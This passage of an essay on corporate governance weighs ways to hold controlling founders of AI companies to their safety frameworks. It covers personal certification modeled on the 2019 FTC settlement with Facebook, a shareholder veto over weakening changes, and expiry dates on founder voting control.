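In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, reached a $5 billion privacy settlement with Facebook. It required the board to have an independent privacy committee whose members could be removed only by a supermajority. Zuckerberg must also personally certify that the company is complying with its privacy programme, and he could face civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely. A similar requirement for a safety framework would give a controlling founder a personal reason to find out whether his staff were following it.

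A veto also has drawbacks, since the people who hold it may be wrong or may block changes that would make models safer. Limiting the veto to changes that weaken the framework would help, but someone would have to decide which changes those are. Reasonable people could disagree, for instance, about whether xAI's June 2026 revision was weaker overall.

An expiry date on the founder's extra votes would be simpler. The charter would convert his shares into ordinary ones after, say, seven or ten years, and shareholders could sue if the company refused to convert them. The founder could use his majority to delete the clause before it took effect, unless the charter required a separate vote of the other shareholders. SpaceX's charter has no expiry date, and Meta could adopt one only if its founder agreed.

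An expiry date on founder voting control would protect safety promises less than the other devices would. It would take years to have any effect, and would then give power to investors, most of whom voted against both AI proposals at Meta in 2026. The board could then dismiss a founder for recklessly breaking a promise, but also for keeping one at great expense.
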